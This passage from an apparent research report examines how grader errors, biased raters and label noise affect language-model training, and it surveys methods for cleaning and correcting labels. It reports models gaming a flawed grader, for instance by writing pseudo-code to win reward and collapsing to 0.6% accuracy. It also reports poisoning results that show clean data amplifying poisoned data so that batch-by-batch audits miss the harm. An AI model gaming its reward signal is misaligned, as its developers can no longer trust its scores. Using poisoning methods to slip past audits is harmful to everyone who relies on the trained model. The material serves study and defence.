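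*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors by training models to do arithmetic with an automatic grader that could be corrupted. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final accuracy. In the systematic case, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word, whether or not the answer was right. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct grader.

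The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A grader that wrongly rewards a word makes few mistakes at first if the model seldom uses that word, but training rewards the word each time it appears. By contrast, a grader that wrongly rejected a common format did little lasting harm, because the model stopped using that format and went on learning.

A reward model trained on human choices can have a similar weakness. If it has learned from lawyers' ratings to always favor a recommendation to hire a lawyer, the language model can get a high score by adding that recommendation to every answer. The penalty for diverging from the starting model should limit this. No study has measured this effect with raters who had a stake in the outcome, but the arithmetic results suggest that a predictable bias in a modest share of the labels could do more damage than a larger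 number of random labels.

Errors also do more harm when they come from the model being trained. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that a model that graded itself lost more accuracy than one whose grader made the same number of errors independently of the model. The GlobalLogic raters who had to ask Gemini when they didn't know something may have created a mild version of this problem.

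### Filtering and correcting labels

Filtering can remove errors only if something distinguishes them from correct labels. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better than the other. This didn't help against random flips, which were as common in clear cases as in close ones. It consistently helped with the other two kinds of noise, where errors were concentrated in close cases, even though it discarded more than half of the data. But the researchers identified clear cases using the same model that defined the correct labels, and a real developer has no such model. Discarding close cases would also remove many of the distinctions that experts are needed to make.

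*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets, using a reward model to score the results. Only one method raised the average score on all four. It removed a pair whenever most of a committee of six existing reward models disagreed with the label. On one safety dataset, this raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5. When Yeh and Li reversed the disputed labels instead of removing the pairs, the score fell to 3.2. If the committee is mistaken, reversal puts a wrong label in the training data, whereas removal only loses a correct one.

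The committee will overrule a specialist who is more accurate than it is, as also happens with gold questions chosen by a reward model. If the committee's members learned from raters with a shared bias, it will discard the honest labels and keep the biased ones.

Noise-robust training keeps the doubtful labels but allows for the chance that they are wrong. In the simplest version, the developer runs the second formula backwards:

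$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If 20% of answers are reversed, an observed rate of 0.62 corrects to the original 0.7. But the error rate *e* is unknown and differs from one question to the next. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate it for each label by comparing the noisy data with a small set of trusted labels, which in their main experiments came from 5% of the training data. They then trained chatbots with the resulting reward models. On one safety test, a chatbot scored 0.67 with an uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best rival method they tried, and 0.79 with theirs. Assuming a single error rate for all labels worked much less well.

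The method's accuracy depends on how accurate the trusted labels are. In these experiments they were correct by definition, because the researchers added the errors to the rest of the data. A hospital that asked radiologists for trusted labels might get the same bias it was trying to remove, and the correction would then spread that bias to everyone else's labels.

Developers can also look for patterns across a contributor's work, because a rater who misreports selectively may submit labels that each look plausible. In *ANML*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) found that when individual errors were hard to spot, weighting data by contributor improved results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging each item separately. These figures come from small datasets of tables and images and may not carry over to language models. Comparing contributors fails if a whole profession has the same bias, since nobody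 stands out.

### When clean data doesn't dilute the harm

Someone who deliberately poisons a dataset can choose errors that do far more damage than random ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of weakening it. In one of their tests, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the rate rose to 16% in one context and stayed the same elsewhere. They suggest that the contrast between clean and poisoned examples teaches the model when the unwanted behaviour applies. An audit that examines each batch of data separately could therefore pass a batch that becomes harmful when combined with others.

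These were deliberately constructed datasets, and nothing suggests that ordinary careless raters would produce the same effect.

### Noise modelled on a stake

Experiments on noisy preferences seldom imitate what a rater with a stake would do. The strategic raters that Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed would choose a direction in which to skew their labels, but the usual procedure, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it, is to swap the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. Even the test that *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls "systematic" moved each label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. The reward model coped well with this, as one would expect, because the shifts had no common direction.

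Feedback providers with a stake would also choose which questions to answer wrongly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons concern whether a tenant needs a lawyer, and lawyers with a stake get all 200 wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, which would hardly matter if the errors were random. Because the errors all fall on one question, the model may learn the wrong answer to it and still lose only two percentage points on a test with the same mix of topics. Averages like those in the table above would barely reveal the problem.

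A more realistic experiment would concentrate the errors on questions where a profession has something to lose, give every simulated member of that profession the same bias, and report accuracy on those questions separately. To study withheld knowledge, researchers could start with complete demonstrations and delete one important step from a quarter, half or all of them. They could then measure how often the trained model includes the step, and whether ratings from people who know about it restore it.
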